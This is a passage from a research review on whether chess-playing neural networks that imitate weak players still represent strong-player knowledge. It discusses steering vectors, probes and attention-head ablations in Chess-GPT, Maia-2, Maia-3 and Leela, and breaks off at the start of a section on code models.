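*Debunking the Chessboard*, a blog post on the chess ability of OpenAI's models, observed that ten random moves often leave one side with a clear advantage. Such advantages alone wouldn't explain why Chess-GPT's win rate fell from 69.6 per cent to 16.7. If they decided many games, wins and losses would tend to even out, and the win rate would move towards 50 per cent. Random openings don't erase differences in strength between engines either. Stockfish at level 2 scores 81.2 per cent against level 0 both from the standard position and after 20 random moves.

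A more serious alternative explanation is that Chess-GPT may be bad at unfamiliar positions, whatever skill it infers. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that learned from an engine's evaluations, so its training did not reward imitating weak players. It reached a rating of 2054 in ordinary fast games on Lichess but only 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Unfamiliarity alone can apparently lower a rating by about 500 points, which is more than Chess-GPT lost.

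*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports something similar in general language models. Far from familiar positions, their play becomes random and they break the rules much more often. The paper treats illegal moves as the more reliable sign of this failure, because the rules are the same in every position. Chess-GPT did fairly well by this measure, since more than 98 per cent of its moves in the steering experiments were still legal.

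Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the loss, since the vector recovers half of it without changing the position, but it may well explain the other half. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* doesn't establish whether the network lacks the remaining strength or whether a less crude intervention could recover it.

The vector might also correct something other than inferred skill. By turn 25, the games of strong and weak players may differ in many ways, such as how even the material is or how many pieces are unprotected. A vector built from these differences could make the activations that later layers receive from a random position more like those from a normal one. If the network's moves were sampled at random from its probabilities, the vector could also prevent occasional blunders by concentrating probability on the network's first choice, as a low sampling temperature does.

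Karvonen built a second skill vector from the probe's weights, and it raised the larger network's win rate on random boards to 42.2 per cent, almost as much as the first. But both vectors rely on the same contrast between strong and weak players' games, so they could share the same side effects. The paper also reports no control with a random vector. That omission weakens the subtraction results, because almost any disturbance makes a network play worse. It matters less for the addition results, since a random vector is unlikely to raise a win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent.

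A clearer test would use familiar positions in which a player has already made several typical beginner's mistakes. The network should still play below its usual strength there, and the vector should still help, if the cause is inferred skill but not if it is unfamiliarity.

### Replications and follow-ups

In *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, Collet (2024) repeated the random-opening experiment with two new 50-million-parameter networks, a transformer and a differently designed network called Mamba. The opponent was an engine slightly weaker than Stockfish level 0. After 20 random moves, the transformer's win rate fell from 71.2 to 42.4 per cent and Mamba's from 74.9 to 45.6. These drops equal about 210 and 220 rating points, half as much as Chess-GPT lost.

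Collet attributes the smaller loss to cleaner training data and to the use of human games instead of games between copies of Stockfish. The second reason can't explain the difference from the networks in Karvonen's paper that were also trained on human games. The filtering is a more plausible reason, since Collet kept only games that White won, with White rated at least 1300 at first and at least 1500 later. If Chess-GPT plays badly after random openings because it imitates weak players, a network trained on fewer of their games should lose less strength. But better data could also make a network more robust in strange positions, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

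Collet also inserted ten random moves at different points in the game and found that they did the most damage at the start. Both explanations are consistent with this, because sound moves before the random ones are evidence of skill, and a later disruption leaves fewer moves in which to make mistakes.

Collet steered the network with a vector made by subtracting its average activations in games it had lost from those in games it had won. The results were mixed, with slight improvements in some settings. The experiment did not directly replicate the skill vector, because one network's wins and losses differ less clearly in skill than the games of strong and weak human players.

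Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, studied editing a chess transformer's activations but did not test the skill vector. They found that, to keep the network's output valid, edits should weaken exponentially as the input gets longer. Chess-GPT received an edit of constant strength throughout the game, so a better-tuned vector might recover more of the model's playing ability.

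### Stating the rating in the game header

General language models can receive the players' ratings directly, because files of chess games usually begin with a header that lists names and ratings. A model that has learned how ratings relate to the quality of moves should predict weaker moves when the header lists low ratings. There is little evidence that general models do this.

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a header for a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. Carlini remarked that the high ratings did not matter much, but did not test this. *Debunking the Chessboard* compared two headers using the same model. It performed at about 1742 with a temperature of 0 under a world championship header with ratings of 2885 and 2812, and at 1752 under an ordinary tournament header with ratings of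 2737 and 2612. Raising the temperature to 0.8 had a far larger effect, lowering the estimate to 1519. Both headers describe elite players, so the comparison can't show how a beginner's rating would affect the model's play.

A low rating might have little effect on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by the software developer Willison (2024), the chess games in GPT-4's training data were all between players rated 1800 or higher. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on a similar collection, it had few beginners' games labelled with ratings to learn from.

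*ChessGPT* (2023) tested a much wider range of ratings. Its model, which is unrelated to Chess-GPT, has about 3 billion parameters and learned from both chess games and text about chess. The researchers stated a rating in the prompt and scored the model's moves by their win rates in recorded games, so that random moves would score about 50. The model scored 59.4 ± 1.0 with a stated rating of 700 to 1000 and 59.8 ± 1.0 with one of 2700 to 3000. The researchers suggest that it had learned an average style of play for all ratings. Win rates in past games measure move quality only roughly, but the scores should still have shown some trend across 2,000 points if the model had made much use of the rating.

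*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that telling gpt-3.5-turbo, an early chat model, to play at a 2000 level made very little difference, whereas adding examples of the output format greatly changed its performance. But the same model did markedly better when continuing games by players rated 1800 or higher than games by players rated below 1400. The moves in those games may have influenced how well it played, but the two sets of games also contain different positions, so some of the gap could come from their difficulty.

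Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct game headers with the players' actual ratings. On test positions from the Maia-2 project, the model predicted the human move 54.9 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for a version of Maia-2 trained on blitz games. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the language model was also given the earlier moves of each game.

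Siu and Istead's own system combines a chess network with a language model and was trained on prompts that describe the players. Its move probabilities shift gradually with the rating in the prompt, so a system can learn to use a rating stated in words when its training explicitly links ratings to moves. None of these experiments measured how well gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays when the header lists low ratings, which would be the closest parallel to lowering Maia-2's rating input.

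## What a chess network still knows when it plays as a novice

Chess-GPT has to infer the players' strength, and random opening moves change both that inference and the position. Maia-2 receives the current board and the two players' ratings but no earlier moves, so researchers can hold the position fixed, lower the rating and see what changes inside the network.

Jiao and colleagues studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting. Simple facts about the board, such as which pieces lack defenders, were about as easy to read from the activations at that setting as at the highest. Retraining only the output layer turned most of the blunders into best moves. Both results have weaknesses, mainly because of Maia-2's design and the choice of test positions.

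### From nine networks to one

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) introduced the original Maia, a set of nine chess networks. They used the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, but trained the networks on human games. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in a single 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900.

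The usual way to weaken a chess engine is to limit how far ahead it searches, but the mistakes this produces are not the ones people make. Versions of Stockfish limited in this way predicted only 33 to 41 per cent of human moves, and all of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. The versions that searched furthest were the best predictors at almost every level of human skill, even though they play far better than the people they were predicting. The Maia networks predicted between 46 and 53 per cent of moves, and each did best on players close to the level it had trained on. Adding a search made their predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse, so Maia plays directly from the network's output.

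Players of different strengths often choose the same move. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared pairs of Maia networks, even the least similar pair agreed in 65 per cent of positions. But the nine networks were trained separately, so each also has its own quirks. In the checkmate puzzle from the start of this report, the original network for 1100-rated players finds the mate and the one for 1700-rated players misses it.

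Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one that takes the rating as an input, partly to remove this kind of inconsistency. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating in 27 per cent of positions for Maia-2 and 1 per cent for the separate networks. One tiny dip disqualifies a position, so the rating still makes a difference in some of the other 73 per cent.

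### Where the rating enters

Maia-2 first passes a position through a board encoder, a stack of 12 convolutional blocks that combine information from neighbouring squares. The encoder produces eight maps of the board, each with one number per square. The network converts each map into a token, a vector of 1,024 numbers, and passes the eight tokens through two transformer blocks. The output layer then averages the tokens and scores every possible move.

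The encoder never receives the rating. The vector for each rating band, which is 128 numbers long, first comes into play in the transformer blocks. It acts on attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information. In attention, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value it takes in. Maia-2 adds a term for the ratings to the queries:

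Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W,

where Q contains the queries computed from the board, e_a and e_o are the rating vectors of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W is a learned matrix. Tang and colleagues call this skill-aware attention. Changing the rating changes how the tokens combine, but the eight maps that leave the encoder are identical for a beginner and a master. The output layer has no rating input either, and its weights are the same at every setting.

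Skill-aware attention improves move prediction only modestly. When the researchers removed it from a version of Maia-2 trained on less data and joined the rating vectors directly to the encoder's output, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 51.8 per cent. However, the rating's late entry into the network matters a great deal for interpreting what the network represents at each rating.

### Two explanations for the same blunder

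Jiao and colleagues propose two explanations for weak play. Under the encoding hypothesis, the network represents relevant facts less reliably at low ratings, so probes for those facts should become less accurate as the rating falls. Under the externalization hypothesis, the network represents the facts just as well at low ratings but uses them differently, so the probes should stay accurate and a limited change to the network should be enough to recover the better move.

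To find suitable positions, the researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess games at all 11 rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions in which the network's first choice is an inferior move up to some rating and the engine's best move at every rating above it. The test set is the 1.15 million of these in which the move at the lowest setting is also a blunder.

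Maia-2 therefore gets every test position wrong at its lowest setting and right at its highest. In ordinary play, though, the novice and expert settings usually choose the same move. Across a broader sample of positions, Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's first choice at most 22 per cent of the time, and changing the opponent's rating altered it at most 6 per cent of the time.

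A moderate change in probability can also change the network's first choice, as in the checkmate puzzle. In such positions, a small intervention could be enough to switch that choice from a blunder to the best move. Results based on first choices can therefore exaggerate both the difference between the settings and the success of an attempt to remove that difference.

### Probing for 172 concepts

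The researchers measured knowledge with 172 yes-or-no concepts, each of which a short program can check from the board. Of these, 128 concern single squares. For each of the 64 squares, one concept is true if the player to move has a piece there with more attackers than defenders, and another is true if the opponent does. The remaining 44 include forks, in which one piece attacks two more valuable ones, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. Others cover possible queen captures and structural features such as having two bishops. The concepts are relevant to the blunders because in 93.6 per cent of the test positions, the high-rated move deals with at least one concept that the low-rated move does not.

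Jiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each combination of concept, rating setting and transformer block, 3,784 in total. Each used up to 10,000 positions, half with the concept and half without, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Average accuracy on new positions was 96.0 per cent after the first block and 95.9 per cent after the second. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points across the 11 settings for a typical concept.

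Fitting a separate probe at each setting could hide a change in how the network represents a concept, so the researchers also tested every probe at the settings it had not been trained on. This reduced accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points on average. The drop was larger for probes trained at the highest setting and tested at the lowest, whose error rate rose from roughly 4 per cent to about 7. The activations shift with the rating, but a probe fitted to the expert setting still works well at the novice one.

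The gap between what a probe can read and what a model does also appears outside chess. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026), a small language model answered yes to every question in a balanced test and so scored 50 per cent, while a probe on its activations classified 89.8 per cent of the same questions correctly.

An accuracy of 96 per cent would mean more with a baseline, such as the untrained networks in Karvonen's experiments. Jiao and colleagues follow the approach of McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), who in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* compared their probes with others that worked directly from the board input. That study found that some facts, such as how many pieces each side has, are trivially easy to read at every layer and from the input itself. Jiao and colleagues compare probes at different ratings, which is the right comparison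 for their hypothesis but doesn't show how many of the 172 concepts Maia-2 has to work out rather than read from the input. A fact that is plain in the input would probably stay readable at almost any rating.

Maia-2's encoder does most of the early processing and produces the same output at every rating. The transformer blocks only add to the residual stream, so any concept that a probe can read from the encoder's output will tend to stay readable unless the additions obscure it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may detect "leftover" information from earlier processing that the rest of the network never uses. Some of the stability across ratings may come from such unused information.

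The result is still true, because if the encoder works out that a knight is under attack, that information is in the network even when it plays as a novice. But Maia-2's design ensures that the encoder does this work regardless of the rating. The result is therefore weaker evidence about networks like Chess-GPT, which has no separate stage shielded from clues about skill and could in principle learn to skip the work for weak players.

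### Retraining the output layer

Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer of Maia-2 to test whether the novice's activations could support better moves. That layer contains about 1.9 million weights, 8.2 per cent of the network's total.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the layer for each concept. A position qualified if it contained the concept, the best move dealt with it, and the move at the lowest rating setting was a blunder that did not. Dealing with a threatened piece means moving or defending it, and dealing with an opponent's piece that has too few defenders means capturing it. Only 71 concepts had the required 500 positions. Each copy was trained on its concept's positions at all 11 rating settings, always with the best move as the correct answer.

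On new positions at settings below 1200, retraining raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. At settings from 1800 to 1999, the share rose only from 89.4 to 91.2 per cent, since there was little left to improve. At the settings where the original network had made mistakes, the average loss measured by the engine fell from 225 to 62 centipawns, and the proportion of blunders fell from 52.5 to 8.0 per cent.

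The new layers might have learned the right answers for the novice's activations during training, so the researchers trained another set using only activations from the highest rating setting. These layers still found the best move 80.0 per cent of the time at settings below 1200. Because the original layer already chose the best move in all of their training examples, training could do little more than widen that move's lead over the alternatives. Much of the wider lead carried over to the novice's activations. The two sets of activations must therefore have a lot in common, at least for these positions.

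It is less clear what the new layers learned. Suppose the concept is that the opponent has a piece on e4 with too few defenders. In all the positions for this concept, the best move captures that piece, so a layer could do well by favouring any capture on e4 and largely ignoring the rest of the board. Testing it on new positions would not reveal this shortcut, because the best move in those positions is also a capture on e4. The shortcut can't explain all of the 82.8 per cent, since several pieces may be able to capture on e4, and a threatened piece often has several places to go, but it probably explains some of it. Testing each layer on positions where its concept is present but the best move is unrelated to it would be a useful check.

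Jiao and colleagues also tested each layer on positions selected for other concepts. At all but the lowest ratings, these mismatched layers found the best move less often, on average, than the original layer. They conclude that each layer learned to act on its own concept and did not become a stronger player in general. That conclusion is fair, but it means they recovered only part of the skill of a stronger player. A program with 71 specialised output layers would still have to decide which one to use in each position, and noticing what matters in a position is a large part of being good at chess.

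The novice's activations can support many of the moves Maia-2 chooses at its highest setting, but the experiment can't reveal any ability beyond that setting. Every correct answer used in training is a move the network already chooses at that setting, and the test set leaves out the positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating.

### Amplifying single features

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the network's activations without changing any of its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Ideally, a single feature corresponds to something people can recognise, such as an attack on a particular square. This autoencoder turned 1,024 numbers from the second transformer block into 16,384 features.

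For each concept, Jiao and colleagues ranked the features by how well they distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it. They then multiplied the top 1 to 20 features by a factor of 2 to 20, converted the result back into activations and ran the rest of the network. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random features.

The table shows how often the first choice was the best move, in per cent, averaged over the 71 concepts.

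| Rating setting | Original network | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The original network scores above zero in the first row because that row combines two rating settings. It is always wrong at the lower setting, below 1100, so it must be right about 29 per cent of the time at the other, which is one step higher. This again suggests that in many of these positions, the network at the lower setting gave the best move a probability not far below that of the move it chose.

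Amplifying random features made almost no difference, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the improvement. The concept features must have some effect on which move the network chooses.

The steering experiment has the same weakness as the retrained layers: the researchers chose which concept to emphasise. They also tuned the number of features and the strength of the amplification separately for each concept and rating, using positions in which acting on the concept was correct. In effect, they strengthened the signal that a knight was in danger when that was the main problem. If the network errs at the novice setting because it gives too little weight to the fact that matters, the researchers supplied the judgement it lacked.

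Even so, the steering result is in one respect better evidence for the externalization hypothesis, because nobody trained the network on the correct moves. Its existing weights had to turn the stronger signal into a suitable move. At ratings below 1200, steering raised the share of best moves by 28 percentage points, although more than half of the network's first choices were still wrong.

Jiao and colleagues also checked whether steering had added knowledge instead of changing how the network used it. Probes trained beforehand became 0.86 percentage points more accurate on the steered activations. The upper end of the confidence interval is 0.98, just inside the one-point margin that they treat as practically no change. A small rise is expected when the amplified features are those that best indicate the concept.

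### What does change with the rating

In the unmodified network, the output layer applies the same weights at every rating. When the network blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at the highest, the 1,024 numbers that the layer receives must already differ. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their success in retraining that layer doesn't mean Maia-2 normally adjusts its skill there. The adjustment must happen earlier, in the transformer blocks, and it changes something that the 172 concept probes mostly miss.

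Probes in the original Maia-2 paper suggest what information the network might retain when it plays as a novice. Tang and colleagues used 500,000 random positions to compare the encoder's output, just before the rating enters, with the final activations. They tested for simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. They also tested for Stockfish's scores, including those for which side stands better overall and how well White's pieces are placed.

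The simple facts were equally easy to read at every rating, but in the final activations the evaluations became easier to read as the rating rose. Tang and colleagues concluded that Maia-2's representation of such concepts depends on skill. The later finding that knowledge stays constant doesn't contradict this, because the results agree on every concept that both papers tested. The two-bishop concept, the queen-capture concept and the possibility of a capture on d3 are stable in both. The 2026 list leaves out the engine evaluations that varied in 2024 and contains only yes-or-no facts that a program can determine without an engine.

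The difference between the two sorts of concept matters when choosing a move. A position may contain a dozen facts about attacked pieces and open lines, most of them irrelevant, and an evaluation combines them into a judgement of how good the position is. Even the later study's threat concepts leave out much of this judgement, because they are based on the number of attackers and defenders and not on what the pieces are worth. A rook attacked by a pawn and defended by one piece does not count as threatened, although an experienced player would move it. The evidence against the encoding hypothesis therefore covers facts about the board, and the 2024 probes suggest that something closer to judgement does weaken at low ratings.

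Tang and colleagues also found that the evaluations were easier to read before the rating entered than afterwards. They suggest that the attention stage may be adjusting for the imperfections of human players. If so, the encoder forms the same assessment of the position at every rating, and the transformer blocks pass on less of it when the rating is low. The assessment is weaker for a novice in the final activations, where the network chooses its move. Whether the network has lost knowledge or is using it differently therefore depends on whether one looks at those activations or at the encoder.

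The drop has other possible explanations. Maia-2 also predicts who will win, using the same final activations. Weak players often fail to win good positions, so an engine's evaluation should be less useful for predicting their results, and the network may therefore keep less of it. The information could also remain in a form that a linear probe can't read, so a low probe score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. McGrath and colleagues found that probe accuracy for threats and material peaked in AlphaZero's early layers and fell sharply in later ones. They suggest that the network either discards such information after using it or encodes it in a more complex way.

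Neither Maia-2 study tests planning. All the concepts on the 2026 list describe the current board, and Jiao and colleagues say that the list does not measure the ability to look several moves ahead. It also leaves out checkmate in one move, so it doesn't cover the mate that Maia-2 misses at 1100. In AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues found that a probe for whether the opponent threatens mate became more accurate throughout the network, which suggests that the later layers were still computing the answer. In Maia-2, the rating could affect this kind of later processing. A network imitating a beginner might therefore detect that a pawn is free to take but do less of the computation needed to detect that taking it loses the queen.

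The probing experiments would be worth repeating on Maia-3. According to *Chessformer*, Maia-3 attaches the ratings to the tokens for all 64 squares at the input, so it has no encoder that processes the position without them. Simple facts might still be equally readable at every rating, but the architecture would no longer guarantee it. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* found that influence in Maia-3 shifts to deeper layers at higher ratings, which is evidence that the model's computation changes with rating.

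## Whether weaker play uses less of the network

A network that plays a beginner's move may first compute the strong player's move and then give it less weight, or it may run a different computation from the start. Maia-3 is better than Maia-2 for testing which of these happens, because the ratings can affect every one of its layers.

The main evidence is a shift towards deeper layers at higher ratings, which David Litman of the Salk Institute reported in September 2026 in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. The shift suggests that the model computes somewhat differently when it imitates weak players, although Litman's method examines only part of each layer.

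### The rating as a point on a line

Maia-2 learned a separate vector for each rating band. Maia-3 learned only two, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000, which is far above any human. According to *Chessformer*, the vector for a rating k is a weighted average of them:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

Maia-3 represents each player's rating as a mix of a weak vector and a strong vector. A rating of 700 is 86 per cent weak and 14 per cent strong, and a rating of 2500 is an equal mix. The token for every square includes both players' rating vectors, which take up 256 of its 352 numbers. The other 96 record which piece stands on the square now and which stood there in each of the previous seven positions. Raising the rating in equal steps moves the input in equal steps along a straight line, so any uneven change in the network's behaviour comes from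 its own processing.

*Chessformer* also supports the theoretical argument that calculation does less to reduce the training loss at low ratings. Making the network larger improved its predictions of strong players several times more than its predictions of weak ones. The paper's explanation is that weak players' moves are unsophisticated but erratic, which leaves a larger network little more to learn. But the training loss doesn't penalise unnecessary calculation, so a trained network might still do it at low ratings.

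### Removing one attention head at a time

Litman used the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward step that processes each square individually. For each position, Litman removed one of the 128 heads at a time by subtracting its output from the residual stream. Litman then measured the change in a particular move's raw score, which the network later converts into a probability, and repeated this at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500.

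The "causal centre of mass" condenses these measurements into one number, the average layer of the heads weighted by how much each one matters. Suppose that removing heads changes a move's score by a total of 0.6 in layer 2, 0.3 in layer 5 and 0.1 in layer 7. The centre of mass is then

(2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 3.4.

If a higher rating leaves layer 2's contribution at 0.6 but raises layer 5's to 0.9 and layer 7's to 0.5, the centre moves to 4.6, even though layer 2 contributes as much as before. The measure ignores direction, so a head that lowers a move's score counts as much as one that raises it.

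The main test moves were forks that attack the king and queen at once. The opponent has to respond to the check and so loses the queen. Litman collected 500 forks each for pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. The main results cover the 238 to 368 positions per piece type in which the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating.

For all four pieces, the centre of mass moved deeper at every one of the 18 rating steps. The total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 for the other three. For rook forks, the centre moved from about layer 3.1 to layer 3.6, so it was still near the middle of the network at a rating of 2500. About half of the shift had happened by a rating of 1100, and more than two-thirds for pawns. The network is apparently much more sensitive to rating at the bottom of the scale.

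In the positions behind these figures, Maia-3 finds the fork even at a rating of 700. The figures show that it reaches the same good move in different ways, but not why it sometimes misses a fork. The shift was similar, at 0.85 layers, across all 500 knight forks, including those it doesn't always choose. But the paper does not compare the forks Maia-3 finds at a low rating with those it misses.

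### Confidence as an alternative explanation

As the rating rises, Maia-3's computation shifts to deeper layers even for moves that become less likely. This suggests that the shift does not simply follow the model's growing confidence in strong moves, because the less likely moves would then shift to shallower layers or not at all. Litman measured two such moves in the same positions: the most likely alternative to the fork, and the most likely blunder that leaves a piece free to take. The alternatives' probability fell from 13–15 per cent at the lowest rating to 6–9 per cent at the highest. The blunders lost a third of their probability in the bishop positions and more than half in the rest. The table shows how many layers deeper each move shifted.

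| Piece that can fork | Fork | Best alternative | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Bishop | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Knight | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Confidence therefore can't explain the general shift. This control is less informative about the additional shift for forks, which are strong moves, but a test on chess puzzles helps. For each puzzle theme, Litman compared the solution's shift with that of the best other move in the same position. The solution shifted 0.30 layers further in puzzles where a knight mates a boxed-in king, but only 0.01 layers further, which is indistinguishable from zero, in puzzles that require a sacrifice. A higher rating presumably makes Maia-3 more confident in sound sacrifices too, so extra confidence in a move doesn't always come with extra depth.

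A second measure uses the logit lens instead of removing heads. The logit lens applies the output layer to the residual stream partway through the network, as if the computation ended there. Litman recorded where a fork's score first passed 75 per cent of its final value, and that point also almost always came later as the rating rose. The logit lens detects only information already in a form the output layer can use, but head removal has different limitations, and the two methods agree.

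### Which heads gain influence

One head in layer 2 contributes a roughly constant 0.5 to 0.75 to a fork's score at all ratings. For knight forks, two deeper heads, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, contribute four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. At a rating of 2500, they account for 30 per cent of the total influence of all the heads. Judging by which squares the heads connect, Litman suggests that the layer 2 head picks out valuable pieces near each other on diagonals, while the layer 5 head connects a valuable piece to the squares from which a knight could fork it. On this account, Maia-3 relies mainly on a general clue when it imitates a weak player, and adds more specialised calculation to it at higher ratings.

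The result counts against one version of the discounting explanation. If late attention heads cancelled out forks that earlier layers had found, removing those heads would change the fork's score a lot at low ratings. The measure ignores whether the score rises or falls, so the centre of mass would be deeper at low ratings. Litman found the opposite. But the feed-forward steps could also do the cancelling, and the experiment did not remove them. A feed-forward step that suppressed forks would make the heads before it look less important than they are.

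The suggested roles of individual heads are much less certain than the depth measurements. In an earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026), Litman studied the smallest Maia-3 network, with 5 million parameters, at a rating of 2700. Removing one head in layer 5 lowered the score of knight forks by 2.94 on average and changed the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions. No other head in that layer changed the score by more than 0.14, so this head looked like a fork detector.

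The next post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), abandoned that interpretation. Removing the same head hardly affected forks by pawns. It also raised the scores of bad knight moves, by 0.78 if they threatened nothing and by 0.27 if they attacked something. Litman now thinks the head grades knight moves in general, and that its most distinctive role is to suppress pointless ones. Litman's interpretation of the two deep heads in the larger network, which was inferred from attention patterns, could also turn out to be wrong.

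The depth result comes from a single author and one small family of networks. Early results for the 5-million- and 79-million-parameter versions are consistent with it, but nobody has yet replicated the study independently.

### Constant facts with changing influence

The shift in depth is compatible with the finding by Jiao and colleagues that simple facts about the board stay readable in Maia-2 at every rating. A probe measures whether information is present, whereas removing a head measures how much that head affects a move. Suppose a probe of the residual stream detects an undefended enemy queen equally accurately at 700 and 2500, but a late head uses this information to add 0.3 to the score of capturing the queen at 700 and 2.0 at 2500. The head then multiplies the odds of the capture against any other move by e^0.3, or about 1.3, at the lower rating and by e^2, or about 7.4, at the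 higher.

Both studies can therefore be right, even about the same network. A network imitating a novice could keep the facts that its early layers extract but do less computation with them in later layers. That would change how the network uses information, as Jiao and colleagues propose, but it would also change what the network computes, because using facts to choose a move is itself a computation. The probes did not cover planning, so they could not have detected a reduction in it.

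### Looking ahead in a network trained to win

The two explanations differ most clearly on planning, because a network can only discount a winning sequence that it has calculated. Researchers have developed ways to detect such calculation, but they have used them on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing itself. Leela normally searches through future positions, with a neural network suggesting moves. The experiments use the network alone, so any looking ahead has to happen in a single pass through its 15 layers.

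In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and a rook then checkmates on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered version of each position, then copied the activations for a single square into the network's run on the original position. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most important other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average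 effect of 0.55. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights. These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one, at least in difficult tactical positions.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that Leela's network represents the fifth move of a sequence, counting both players' moves, and weak evidence that it represents the seventh. The network also represents more than one line of play. The effects vary greatly with the type of position, including whether the pieces land on the same squares and whether checkmate is near.

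Litman's result does not seem to show that Maia-3 looks further ahead at higher ratings, as stronger human players do. Depth in a network is different from depth of planning. If the shift reflected longer calculation, it should have grown with the length of the solution, but in the puzzle test Litman found similar additional shifts for checkmates in one, two and three moves (0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers).

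### When a network finds the move and rejects it

Leela also provides a real example of discounting. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to read moves from each layer of its network, then ran a tournament between the layers. Play was still rated about 1120 after 12 of the 15 layers, compared with about 2270 for the complete network, so most of its strength becomes visible only at the end. In some puzzles, though, the network ranked the correct move first partway through and later replaced it with a worse one.

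Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The future moves were still present and still affected the score of the correct first move, so the network had apparently calculated the solution but not played it. In 87 per cent of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. In 63 per cent, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it. Litman's experiment removes only attention heads, so it could easily miss such an override.

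The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Random steering vectors had much less effect. But on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also led the network to solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering towards aggression evidently does more than uncover answers the network has already found, and puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves. The look-ahead tests are therefore better evidence of discounting than the recovery rate is.

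Leela's training did not encourage it to discount these solutions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, the search put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move. Maia-3's training does encourage discounting at low ratings, because novices often miss sacrifices, but this doesn't show that Maia-3 calculates the solutions in the first place.

No published study appears to have tested for look-ahead in a network trained to imitate people, at any rating. Maia-3 would be a good candidate because, like Leela, it has one token for each square. Researchers could take puzzles that it solves at 2500 but misses at 700, and check that it represents the third move at 2500. If that move were still readable at 700 and still raised the score of the correct first move, the network would be doing the strong player's calculation and discounting the result.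 If the third move were readable but didn't affect the first move's score, the network would be calculating the sequence without using it. If both signs disappeared, it would probably not be calculating the sequence at all.

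## Code models that continue buggy code with more bugs

Code models have no rating input like Maia-3's, so they can infer a programmer's ability only from the text of the file, where bugs are an obvious clue. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found that a code model writes worse code when its prompt contains bugs. The result fits the theory that predictive models adjust to the skill of the person they imitate, but later experiments suggest other causes, including plain copying.

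### The Codex experiment

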